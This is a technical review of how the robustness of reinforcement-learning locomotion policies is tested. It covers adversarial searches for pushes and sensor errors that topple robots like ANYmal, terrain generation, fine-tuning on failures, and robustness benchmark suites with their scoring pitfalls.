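With observation noise of 0.04, TERL scored 0.92 on the scale used in the charts and SAC scored 0.72. Nearly all of this gap existed before the noise was added, since TERL kept only 2.2 percentage points more of its own noise-free return than SAC did. RPC was slightly better than TERL at the strongest noise levels. TERL's advantage over SAC was larger under changed mass, at about 6 to 7 percentage points, although these percentages have no error bars. The paper also describes this test as a change in gravity, so it is unclear what changed.

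A better test compares policies with nearly the same nominal return. You et al. did this on Walker Stand, where SAC scored 985, MTC 983 and RPC 980. MTC had the highest return under strong observation noise, action noise and mass changes. Giving predictability more weight there increased robustness without lowering nominal return. This is the clearest evidence that the predictability bonus itself improves robustness, but the task was standing upright rather than walking.

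Return and robustness have to be traded off only when a policy can no longer improve in both. SAC's policies on Hopper Stand were far from that point, so a better training method could raise both. On Walker Stand, all three methods came close to the maximum return, but their policies differed in robustness. Return alone therefore doesn't determine how robust a policy is, and it is possible to choose the more robust of two policies with similar returns.

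The trade-off may be harder to avoid when the reward keeps increasing with speed, as in the Gymnasium versions of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The DeepMind Control tasks cap the reward for each step, so running faster than the target speed adds no reward. The trade-off may also depend on how a method introduces difficulty. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a clear trade-off on MuJoCo tasks when the size of the uncertainty set was fixed throughout training. Starting with a small set and enlarging it as the policy improved largely overcame this trade-off.

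### What a sound ranking study would need

A study needs many algorithms as well as many seeds to find out whether benchmark return predicts robustness. The average of the 20 coefficients from 2019 is −0.43. If that were the true correlation, a study would need about 40 algorithms to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. More seeds would make each algorithm's scores more accurate but would not add data points to the correlation.

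Comparing two algorithms is more practical, but it still takes many training runs. PPO's robustness score for Walker2d under domain shift had a mean of 2,114 and a spread of 567 between seeds. If that spread is a standard deviation and the other algorithm's is similar, detecting a 20% difference with 80% probability takes about 30 seeds per algorithm. With 12 seeds per algorithm, the difference would have to be about 32%. Extra test episodes cannot replace extra seeds, because they only retest the same policies.

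Chen and colleagues used five seeds and 20 test episodes per condition, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the seeds rather than the episodes. Resampling the seeds accounts for differences between training runs, but five seeds are too few to rank algorithms with similar scores.

A fair comparison also gives each algorithm the same number of tuning trials and chooses all settings by the same criterion. You, Wang and Liu chose TERL's bonus weight from two values by testing both on every task, but kept SAC's default settings. Researchers can tune for nominal return to learn which algorithm is more robust when developers optimize the usual benchmark score. To learn which can become more robust, they need to tune for robustness, using one set of perturbations for tuning and another for the final test. They should also decide in advance when to stop training or how to select a saved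 policy, because return and robustness can diverge late in training.

A robust method should be compared with the algorithm it builds on. In RobustRLlib, methods that train in disturbed simulators scored 9.6 points higher than the average standard algorithm, but only 6.6 points higher than their own base algorithms. Part of their apparent advantage came from building on better-than-average algorithms.

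The choice of perturbations can favor one method even if every algorithm faces the same test. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against attacks of one size were robust to that size but not to much smaller or larger ones. A test at only one size would favor the agent trained at the closest size. Researchers should choose several sizes and places to apply the perturbations before seeing the results, and publish the full curves of performance against size along with any average.

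Comparisons of algorithms should report both nominal return and the share of it kept under perturbation, since either alone can be misleading. A Hopper that stands still earns about 1,000 points and may keep nearly all of them on a slippery floor. One that runs may drop from 3,800 to 1,900, keeping a smaller share of its return but still earning more than the one that stands still.

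## Searching for the disturbance that makes a robot fall

The stress tests described so far use disturbances that researchers choose in advance or draw at random. A policy can pass thousands of these trials and still have a weakness that only a particular sequence exposes. An algorithm can search for such weaknesses by trying disturbances, measuring how close the robot comes to falling and using the results to choose the next ones.

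### How much a test without falls can prove

If a robot falls with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no falls in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no falls in 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a fall.

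*SafeMind* (Zhang, Shu and Mo, 2026) tests a controller of the same name for four-legged robots, which corrects commands likely to break safety limits. The tests covered 200 episodes in each of four scenarios: a 50 N push, a sudden drop in the friction coefficient to below 0.1, a 300-millisecond loss of perception and a 10 cm drop in the ground. SafeMind had no failures, while the other controllers tested failed in 3% to 8% of episodes. This is good evidence that SafeMind is more reliable than the worst of those controllers, but its own failure rate in each scenario could still be as high as 1.5%. The robot also broke at least one safety limit in 1.1% to 2.4% of time steps, which the failure count leaves out.

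The bound on the failure rate applies only to disturbances drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. A robot that survives 200 pushes of 50 N may still fail often at 60 N, or under two 50 N pushes in quick succession.

Random tests are especially poor at finding harmful sequences. Suppose a robot falls only if a sideways force points in the correct direction during each of 20 successive intervals. If the test picks left or right at random each time, a run of 20 intervals matches the pattern about once in a million attempts. An adversary that receives the robot's state can find the pattern much faster, because a partly correct sequence makes the robot sway more.

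### Rewarding an adversary for a fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used PPO to train adversaries that make the four-legged ANYmal fall. Their first target was a simple blind policy without memory, walking at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation. The adversary received the same observations as the policy and pushed the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 N along each axis. Until the robot failed, the adversary's reward at each step was

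$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = -1 + c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\text{lim}}} - 1\Big)$$

The −1 penalizes every step without a failure, so the adversary scores highest by causing a failure quickly. Falls are rare early in training, so at that stage this penalty alone gives the adversary little guidance. The other terms reward progress toward a fall. The quantity $g_z$ is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as the body tilts, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and the last term counts joint torques $\tau_j$ above their limits.

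Adversaries trained on reward alone tended to jump back and forth between the most extreme disturbances, which real pushes and sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore made the attacks smoother by adding a penalty on the weights of the adversary's network, which limits how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly.

They compared the adversary with four standard push tests on the same policy:

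- A constant force, chosen at random.
- Random forces that changed every two seconds.
- The maximum force in a random direction, also changing every two seconds.
- A random force lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary caused one every time. The failure rate under random pushes could still be below 0.3%, because random pushes would almost never produce the adversary's sequences.

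The adversary's advantage was not only its training, because it could also change the force at every policy step. Random forces that changed as often would have been a closer comparison, although they would largely have cancelled each other out.

A contest with human testers partly addresses this concern. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same policy with joysticks. The volunteers could push with up to 100 N along each axis and change the robot's sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each had five minutes to make the robot fall, and only three succeeded. Against these three, the robot survived for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. The researchers also trained an adversary for the contest that received no joint readings and could act only five times per second. It still made the robot fall in 1.38 seconds on average.

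The contest suggests that a short session of pushing a robot by intuition, a common way to check a controller, can easily miss a serious weakness. It does not show how well people could do with practice similar to the adversary's, which had trained extensively in simulation.

### Why negating the policy's reward did not work

A simpler design gives the adversary the negative of the policy's reward, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. Game theorists call this a *zero-sum* game. Shi and colleagues tested it along with versions of their own reward that lacked one part:

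| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Made the robot fall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the policy's reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for steps without a failure | 280 | No |
| No reward for tilting or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for excess torque | 720 | Yes |

The zero-sum adversary made the robot follow its commands badly and use large torques, but did not make it fall. This is because the policy's reward combines many goals, such as following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and saving torque. A robot that staggers along can have a negative reward at every step, while a fall brings a reward of zero. If the adversary can hold the policy's reward at −0.5 per step, it gains 100 points by keeping the robot upright for another 200 steps, which it would lose by knocking the robot over.

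Hopper's reward makes this strategy less useful. The bonus for staying upright usually keeps the reward positive, so a policy that falls loses all its future reward. A zero-sum adversary may therefore work on a standard benchmark but fail on a robot with a more complicated reward.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, also reward the adversary directly for causing falls. A penalty for each step at which it intervenes encourages it to save its attacks for when the robot is most vulnerable.

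### Attacking a competition-winning policy

The next target was much harder. It was the map-guided ANYmal policy by Miki and colleagues, which the team CERBERUS used in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition organized by a US defense research agency. The policy rarely failed in the field. The adversary could interfere in three ways:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
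| Velocity commands | ±0.5 m/s forward and sideways, ±0.5 radians per second for turning |
| Error in the robot's estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 20 milliseconds, so a complete reversal took at least 0.4 seconds.

Shi and colleagues used only commands and orientation errors in their trials on a real ANYmal, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces. The attack toppled the robot on flat ground in simulation. The real robot lost its balance in the same way, but an early stop kept it from hitting the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality.

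The close match with the real robot shows that the weakness exists outside the simulator. The evidence that the policy is safe at 2° is weaker, because it comes from a scaled-down attack. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might find a different sequence that works.

In simulation, adversaries that controlled only the commands, only the orientation errors or only the forces never made the robot fall, but every combination of two or three did. Testing one kind of disturbance at a time would therefore have found no weakness. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' training experiments, combined faults also reduced performance far more than single ones.

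The terrain could help the adversary too. In simulation, one adversary that received the terrain map turned the robot toward the edge of a staircase before making it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

An adversary with the same limits on commands and orientation errors also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 under model predictive control, so the weakness is not unique to neural networks.

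Shi and colleagues left joint-sensor errors out of the search because modern joint sensors are very accurate. They also left out errors in the 208 terrain heights that the policy receives, although they consider these a likely weakness. The search therefore could not find falls caused by a false trench or a missing step in the map.

### Fine-tuning on the failures

Once a search has found a failure, developers can train the policy on it. Shi and colleagues resumed training the competition policy in simulation, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because frequent attacks can make a policy overcautious.

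They then trained a new adversary, which could not topple the fine-tuned policy even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. The original policy quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, while the fine-tuned one reacted and recovered better. Fine-tuning had little effect on normal walking. Across four kinds of terrain, the average velocity error changed by at most 0.008 m/s, and the average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 N·m.

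The new adversary's failure does not rule out a successful attack, because each training run tends to settle on a single strategy. Another experiment shows that fine-tuning against one attack can leave a policy vulnerable to a similar one. The researchers trained a simple policy with pushes only from within 45° of straight ahead or straight behind. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the policy withstood stronger pushes to the left, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. A second round of fine-tuning improved its resistance on both sides.

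Training with random pushes protected the policy less than training against the adversary did. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 N tolerated more force than one trained without pushes, but an adversary with the same 100 N maximum could still make it fall. Fine-tuning that policy against the adversary raised its tolerance further. Shi and colleagues compared the three policies by lowering each adversary's maximum force step by step until it could no longer cause a fall. This gives only an upper limit on the smallest disturbance that causes a fall, because a better adversary might need less force.

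### Searching for many kinds of difficult terrain

Developers usually want to know about many different failures, but an adversary may keep finding the same one. Shi and colleagues got some variety by changing the reward, which produced attacks that made the body hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. A *quality-diversity* algorithm looks for variety systematically. It sorts solutions into cells by type and keeps the best one it finds in each.

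In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) used this approach to find terrain where a given policy fails. They tested it on simulated versions of ANYmal and the two-legged robot Cassie. Each terrain was 16 m long and 8 m wide and had eight overlapping bumps or hollows, each up to 25 cm high or deep. Eight parameters set the position, width, steepness, rotation and height of each bump or hollow, so each terrain had 64 parameters.

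The algorithm classified failures using five penalties: those for errors in forward, sideways and turning speed, for hard foot impacts, and for stumbles against vertical surfaces. It calculated each penalty's share of the total and grouped the terrains by these shares in steps of 10%. For Cassie, it also separated terrains where the pelvis hit the ground from those where it did not.

Small changes in the starting posture could lead to completely different outcomes on the same terrain, so the robot crossed each one 20 times. The algorithm then scored the terrain by

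$$f = \sum_{j} (\text{mean}_j - \text{std}_j) - 2u$$

where the mean and standard deviation of penalty $j$ cover the 20 attempts and $u$ is the share of attempts without a pelvis collision. If no attempt ends in a collision, $u$ counts as zero. The score therefore favors terrain that causes large penalties in much the same way each time.

The Cassie search ran 4 million attempts in about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards. It produced 930 terrains, 598 of which caused at least one pelvis collision in 20 attempts. The ANYmal search produced 1,129 terrains. Some failures surprised the researchers. On a raised strip of one particular width, Cassie consistently turned to one side, which a tester using a few hand-designed strips might have missed. In another case, ANYmal straddled an obstacle and kept hitting it with a rear leg.

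Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then fine-tuned each robot's original policy in three ways: on hand-designed terrain only, on a mix of hand-designed and difficult random terrain, or on a mix of hand-designed terrain and terrain from the search. The table gives success rates, with an episode counted as a success if the robot's pelvis or body never hit anything:

| Robot and test terrain | Hand-designed only | With difficult random terrain | With terrain from the search |
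|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-designed | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, difficult random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, from the search | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal, hand-designed | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, difficult random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, from the search | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

A Cassie policy succeeded in 99.7% of episodes on hand-designed terrain but in only 74.3% on new terrain from the search. The hand-designed test therefore made the policy look much more reliable than it was.

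The case for using the search in training is less clear. Training on difficult random terrain alone brought 13.3 of the 21.4 points that Cassie gained on terrain from the search, and 27.8 of ANYmal's 31.6 points, and random terrain is much easier to produce. The search added most for Cassie. Policies trained with it also did better on the difficult random terrain, which suggests that they had not simply memorized one style of ground.

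Some of the terrain may be unrealistic or impossible to cross, and failing on such terrain does not reveal a flaw in the policy. The high success rates don't rule this out, because a robot that gets stuck without a body collision still counts as successful.

### A failure search on humanoids in 2026

In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) searched for pushes that make SONIC fail. SONIC is a learned controller that makes a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate human movements. They pushed the robot's pelvis for 0.1 seconds at two chosen points in a dance. At each point, they increased the strength until the robot failed, then tried strengths between the last success and the first failure. The failure-causing pushes they selected had impulses of about 79 and 91 N·s, enough to change the 35 kg robot's velocity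 by 2.25 and 2.6 m/s.

This search is much narrower than a learned adversary's because it varies the strength of one push at a time and cannot find a harmful sequence of small disturbances. It was meant to find useful training cases. For each failure, the researchers looked for a brief correction to SONIC's commands that would prevent it. They accepted a correction only if the robot's movements in a set of earlier successes stayed exactly the same.

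They then tested the controller on 48 new pushes close to the two failures. SONIC alone survived 20, and the version with both corrections survived those 20 and 13 more. When the team repeated the whole process twice, the number of pushes survived rose only from 25 to 29 and from 25 to 30, because each repetition produced only one acceptable correction. On a lunging movement, the number survived rose from 13 to 18.

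Across four movements on two simulated humanoid systems, Li and colleagues found that dropping the protection for earlier successes would let the robot survive 33 more of the new pushes. But the robot would also fail under 11 new pushes that the protected version survived, and in 8 of the earlier successes. A developer who fixes a failure should therefore repeat old tests as well as the one that exposed it. The study did not include a real robot.

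### Whether worst cases occur in use

The failures these searches find may never happen in real use. An adversary can time each orientation error to match the robot's movements and the current command, while ordinary sensor errors aren't chosen to make it fall. Training against very unlikely attacks might then make a robot slower or more cautious for no practical benefit.

Shi and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing ANYmal's own orientation estimate with motion-capture data while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. They found peak errors of almost 3°. The attack that toppled the robot therefore used errors of a size that occurs even in easy conditions, and errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and after a push.

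These measurements show that errors of this size are realistic, but not that the harmful sequence is likely. The robot walked normally despite errors of nearly 3°, so the timing and the accompanying commands must matter a great deal. But real errors often coincide with trouble such as a slipping foot, so bad timing may be more common than if errors occurred at random.

Even a very rare sequence of disturbances can matter when many robots are in use. Suppose a sequence that makes the robot fall occurs once in 10 million steps. A random test of 1,000 episodes, each lasting 20 seconds at two steps per second, covers 40,000 steps and has about a 0.4% chance of including it. At the same pace, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each walk eight hours a day would take 57.6 million steps and have about six such falls daily.

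Many current policies also have failures common enough to find without an adversary. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robot, trained a network to predict unsafe events such as leg collisions, then gave the policy more practice in situations with a high predicted risk. In a simulated test weighted toward harder terrain, the resulting policy failed in 4.8% of episodes, compared with 6.2% for a method that favors situations where the policy's return is improving. On real robots, their method reduced lower-leg collisions by 63%. A few hundred random episodes are enough to reveal failures this frequent, and it probably makes sense to fix them before looking for one-in-a-million sequences.

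*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) tested collision-avoidance software with preset amounts of sensor noise, delay and crowding; despite the word "adversarial" in its title, it did not run a search. The paper also describes adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely failures rather than any failure. To apply this method to walking robots, a tester would need to know how often different errors, commands and pushes occur together, which developers could estimate from the logs of robots in daily use.

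## Standard test suites

A failure search adapts to the policy it attacks, so its results are a poor basis for deciding which of two policies is more robust. For that, both policies have to face the same test. A test suite is a published set of tests, usually with code, that different laboratories can run on their own policies. For the results to be comparable, a suite has to fix five things:

- **Tasks**, down to the version of each robot.
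- **Perturbations**, with their ranges and how often each value changes.
- **What training may include.** A policy that trained with heavy torsos has an advantage over one that first meets them in the test. Packer and colleagues handled this by giving separate scores for each combination of training and test conditions.
- **The score.**
- **Training seeds**, including how the results from different seeds combine into one number.

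### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), by Zouitine and colleagues, has six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, HumanoidStandup, Walker and a pendulum on a cart. Each task has several uncertainty sets, and the larger sets vary more physical parameters. Hopper's smallest set varies only friction, the next adds torso mass and the largest adds thigh mass. The pendulum's largest set varies two parameters. A program runs the policy at every point of an evenly spaced grid of parameter values and records the lowest and the average return.

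The published comparison uses the three-parameter sets, so it leaves out the pendulum. Each algorithm trained for five million steps with ten seeds, and each policy ran five episodes at every grid point. TD3 trained only in the nominal environment. Domain randomization drew new parameters from the test range for every episode, and M2TD3 trained against an adversary that chose parameters from that range. RARL also trains against an adversary, but in its original version the adversary applies forces to the robot instead of choosing parameters.

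These are the worst-case returns:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 | −546 | 69 | 64,577 | 114 |
| Domain randomization | 20 | 2,211 | 245 | 64,887 | 1,318 |
| RARL | 960 | −212 | 170 | 67,822 | 360 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 2,032 | 274 | 71,901 | 2,214 |

And these are the average returns over the grid:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
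|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 | 2,351 | 733 | 100,533 | 2,965 |
| Domain randomization | 7,501 | 6,170 | 1,688 | 110,940 | 4,611 |
| RARL | 4,651 | 207 | 276 | 104,765 | 2,493 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 4,001 | 1,193 | 109,598 | 4,311 |

M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return on four of the five tasks, while domain randomization had the highest average return on all five. This matches the theory, since M2TD3 maximizes the lowest return and domain randomization maximizes the mean. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, RARL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 but a lower average.

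Results varied widely between seeds, so some of these leads are uncertain. Judging by the published standard deviations, M2TD3 had a clearly better worst-case return than plain TD3 on every task except HumanoidStandup. It clearly beat domain randomization's worst-case return only on Ant, while domain randomization had a clearly better average return than M2TD3 on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

Even the best worst-case score can be a failure. M2TD3 scored 274 points on Hopper, far below the return for standing still, so its policy almost certainly fell early.

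A fifth method, NR-MDP, trained the policy against an adversary that interfered with its actions. The policy's worst-case performance was below plain TD3's on all five tasks, so training against one kind of disturbance gave no protection against another and may have done harm.

### How normalization changes the order

HumanoidStandup returns are in the tens of thousands and Hopper's are in the hundreds, so a plain average over tasks would mostly reflect HumanoidStandup. Zouitine and colleagues therefore rescale each method's return $v$ before averaging:

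$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert}$$

After rescaling, TD3 always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 on these tasks. Averaged over the five tasks, the worst-case score is 0.52 for domain randomization and 0.33 for RARL. Without the rescaling, RARL's mean is slightly higher, at 13,820 points compared with 13,736 for domain randomization.

The order of the methods after rescaling also depends on the reference method. If domain randomization replaces M2TD3 in the formula, it scores 1 by definition and RARL scores about 3.8 from the same returns. This happens because domain randomization barely improved on TD3 in Ant and HumanoidStandup. Dividing by those small improvements turns RARL's moderate gains there into scores of 7.6 and 10.5, which outweigh the other three tasks. M2TD3 ranks first with either reference.

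The published formula has a milder version of the same problem. On HumanoidStandup, one unit of the score equals 7,324 points, which is less than a third of the standard deviation across M2TD3's seeds. HumanoidStandup makes up a fifth of the final average, so that fifth is mostly noise.

Fixed reference returns, such as those Chen and colleagues use in RobustRLlib, keep the scale the same when a competing method changes. But they implicitly weight the tasks, because a task counts for more when its two references are close together. Counting the tasks on which each method leads avoids this weighting but ignores the size of each lead. By that count, domain randomization has a better worst case than RARL on three of five tasks.

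### Hand-picked ranges and coarse grids

The RRLS parameter ranges are based on those in the study that introduced M2TD3. Some are odd choices for a general test of robustness. For example, Hopper's normal torso mass is 3.53 in the simulator's units, but the test range runs from 0.1 to 3.0. Every torso tested is therefore at least 15% lighter than normal, and the lightest has about a thirty-fifth of the normal mass.

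Ant's range, by contrast, is too wide. One part of its front left leg normally has a mass of 0.04, but the range extends to 3.0, nine times the mass of the normal torso. A robot with such a leg hardly resembles a damaged or overloaded version of the original. Because the worst-case score depends only on the hardest point in the range, a few extreme bodies like this can decide the ranking.

The grid can miss failures that lie between its points, which makes a policy look more robust than it is. Noise has the opposite effect, because the score is the lowest of many noisy averages. Suppose a policy has the same true mean return at all 1,000 grid points, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 500. An average of five episodes then has a standard error of 224, and the lowest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 725 below the true mean. A tester can remove most of this error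 by running fresh episodes at the few worst grid points and computing the score from those episodes alone.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) searches for the worst-case parameters during training with CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Raffin and colleagues used to tune their oscillators. The paper notes that grid search will not scale to larger uncertainty sets, but still scores its final policies on a uniform grid. Testing with both a search and a grid would be better, since each can find low-scoring parameters that the other misses.

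### Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib

Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, is much broader than RRLS, which covers little beyond changed bodies, friction and small forces. It has more than 60 tasks, including some for walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of cooperating policies. Users can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, at every step or only occasionally, and can combine several disturbances. They can apply the disturbance during both training and testing, or only during testing. The second option is a stress test of a fixed policy.

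Gu and colleagues used the second protocol to test PPO on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise. They published the results as charts, and Wibowo and colleagues give them as numbers:

| Noise in the test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

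Sensor noise and motor noise with equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances, as Wibowo and colleagues point out. An error of 0.10 is about 6 degrees for a joint angle and 5% of the full range from −1 to 1 for a motor command. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that PPO is more than twice as sensitive to bad sensors as to bad motors. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of PPO on Walker2d, noise of size 0.2 did slightly more harm when added to actions than when added to observations.

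Training with noisy rewards seemed to help. Policies trained with reward noise of 0.10 and 0.15 scored 6,812 and 6,351 in the undisturbed simulator, 18% and 10% above the baseline. But these policies were trained separately from the baseline, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain gains of this size.

Robust-Gymnasium can also use a large language model as the adversary. The model receives a description of the task, the robot's current state and its reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on. With PPO on Ant, these attacks reduced the return more than random noise drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8. Attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. Random noise is a weak comparison, though, and the experiment did not include a trained adversary like the one Shi and colleagues used against ANYmal. Using a language model also makes the test hard to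 standardize, because a newer version may choose different disturbances.

Robust-Gymnasium is a toolkit for building tests, and its flexibility makes results harder to compare. Each team picks its own tasks, disturbances, disturbance sizes and protocol, so two teams can both report results on it without sharing a single test condition.

RobustRLlib specifies more of the test. Chen and colleagues implemented 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, with 273 perturbation settings. Each algorithm trains by its usual procedure, and the frozen policies are then tested on the same settings. In the main comparison of 20 algorithms, the robust ones scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest of four perturbation levels, but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups got worse as the perturbations grew. A suite with only the mildest level would therefore have shown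 about twice as large an advantage for robust training as one with only the most severe level.

Chen and colleagues also tested two of the strongest robust algorithms on Hopper with combined disturbances. Latency alone cut the score by about two thirds, and changes to the robot's physics cut it even more. All the disturbances together lowered the score more than any one of them did.

### RoboGauge

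A high score on a simulated benchmark may not predict performance on a real robot. RoboGauge, a test suite for four-legged robots without cameras, was built to find out whether it does. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) train policies in the Isaac Gym simulator and test them in another, MuJoCo. A policy that exploits quirks of Isaac Gym should do worse in MuJoCo.

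The test covers flat ground, waves, obstacles, and slopes and stairs in both directions. All except the flat ground have ten levels of difficulty. The paper describes variations in payload, latency and sensor noise as well as friction, but the nine settings in its published configuration are all friction coefficients, from 0.2 to 1.0. For each terrain and friction, a search finds the highest level $L$ at which the robot reaches its goal in at least 80% of five runs. The program then measures how well it moves at that level. Eight measures, including speed errors, motor power and the margin before the feet slip, combine into a quality score $Q$ between 0 and 1. The score for that terrain and friction is

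$$S = 0.09\,(L - 1) + 0.19\,Q$$

The final score is the average over all terrains and frictions. A robot that moves well at level 7 ($Q = 0.9$) gets 0.711, and one that moves badly at level 8 ($Q = 0.4$) gets 0.706. The designers made a judgment when they chose weights that rate these two robots almost equally. Chance also affects which levels a policy passes. With five runs, a policy whose true success rate is 60% still passes a level about a third of the time.

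Wu and colleagues compared their own policy, which divides its work among several small "expert" networks, with three earlier methods. They then ran all four on a real Unitree Go2:

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Mean level | Sideways pulls survived | Slippery stairs climbed | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.671 | 7.85 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 6.83 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
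| HIM | 0.538 | 6.19 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 5.74 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The policy with the best score also performed best on the real robot, by a wide margin. Training progress would have been a worse guide, because this policy had not consistently reached the hardest terrain during training. The evidence is weaker for the other three policies. Their order under sideways pulls matches their order by score, but 11, 8 and 7 successes out of 20 are too close to separate them, and HIM and CTS swapped places on the stairs. The pulls are also a useful check because the published test settings include no pushes or pulls.

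Wu and colleagues also compared RoboGauge's measurements with motion-capture and sensor data from the real robot, using a policy that had done well in training but badly in reality. RoboGauge matched the real data more closely than the training simulator did on five of six measures, including turning speed and motor power. For linear speed, its mean error was about four times as large (0.087 compared with 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1). The comparison covered only one policy on flat ground and low stairs, so it is limited evidence for the accuracy of either simulator.

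### MSK-Bench

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated human body driven by 416 muscles instead of motors. The muscles respond to commands with a delay. The suite has 22 tasks: six about keeping a posture, six about moving around and ten that involve stairs, doors or other objects.

The robustness test adds Gaussian noise to the actions (up to 0.20) or the observations (up to 0.10), or varies muscle strength (up to 0.20). For each kind of perturbation, the score is the area under the curve of success rate against perturbation size, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Ou and colleagues trained four algorithms separately on every task. DepRL changes how the policy explores, and DynSyn-SAC adds structure to the muscle commands:

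| Measure | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks (%) | 52.0 | 48.4 | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| Success, six locomotion tasks (%) | 81.3 | 41.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robustness to action noise | 46.7 | 53.1 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Robustness to observation noise | 43.4 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Robustness to muscle strength | 34.8 | 39.8 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| Mean robustness | 41.6 | 43.7 | 11.4 | 3.1 |

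The ranking reverses between overall success and mean robustness, but the evidence for a real reversal is weak because the gaps are only 3.6 and 2.1 points and the scores have no error bars. DepRL also scores higher under action noise than in the ordinary test, possibly because the ordinary success rate was measured in the training environment with its own noise left on, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The results for PPO and SAC are much clearer, since neither succeeded on any locomotion task here, although both are standard choices for robots with motors.

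In a separate comparison, a policy that imitates human movement did well at standing, walking and running, even with altered muscle strength, but failed every attempt at stairs, including those without perturbation. A test that only varied muscle strength during walking would not have revealed this weakness. Ou and colleagues later reached 100% success on the stairs by training corrections to the policy's actions and changing its objectives and timing.

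### The suites side by side

| Suite | Tasks | Perturbations | What training may include | Score | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | 6 in MuJoCo | Mass and friction; small forces | The full test range | Lowest and average return on a grid | 10 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | More than 60 | Observation, action, reward, environment | User's choice | User's choice, usually return | User's choice |
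| RobustRLlib | Walking, arms, navigation, driving | 273 settings, including latency | Each method's usual procedure | Return between two fixed references | 5 |
| RoboGauge | 7 terrains, one quadruped | Terrain difficulty and friction | Similar terrain and overlapping friction | Level reached plus quality | Best of 3 |
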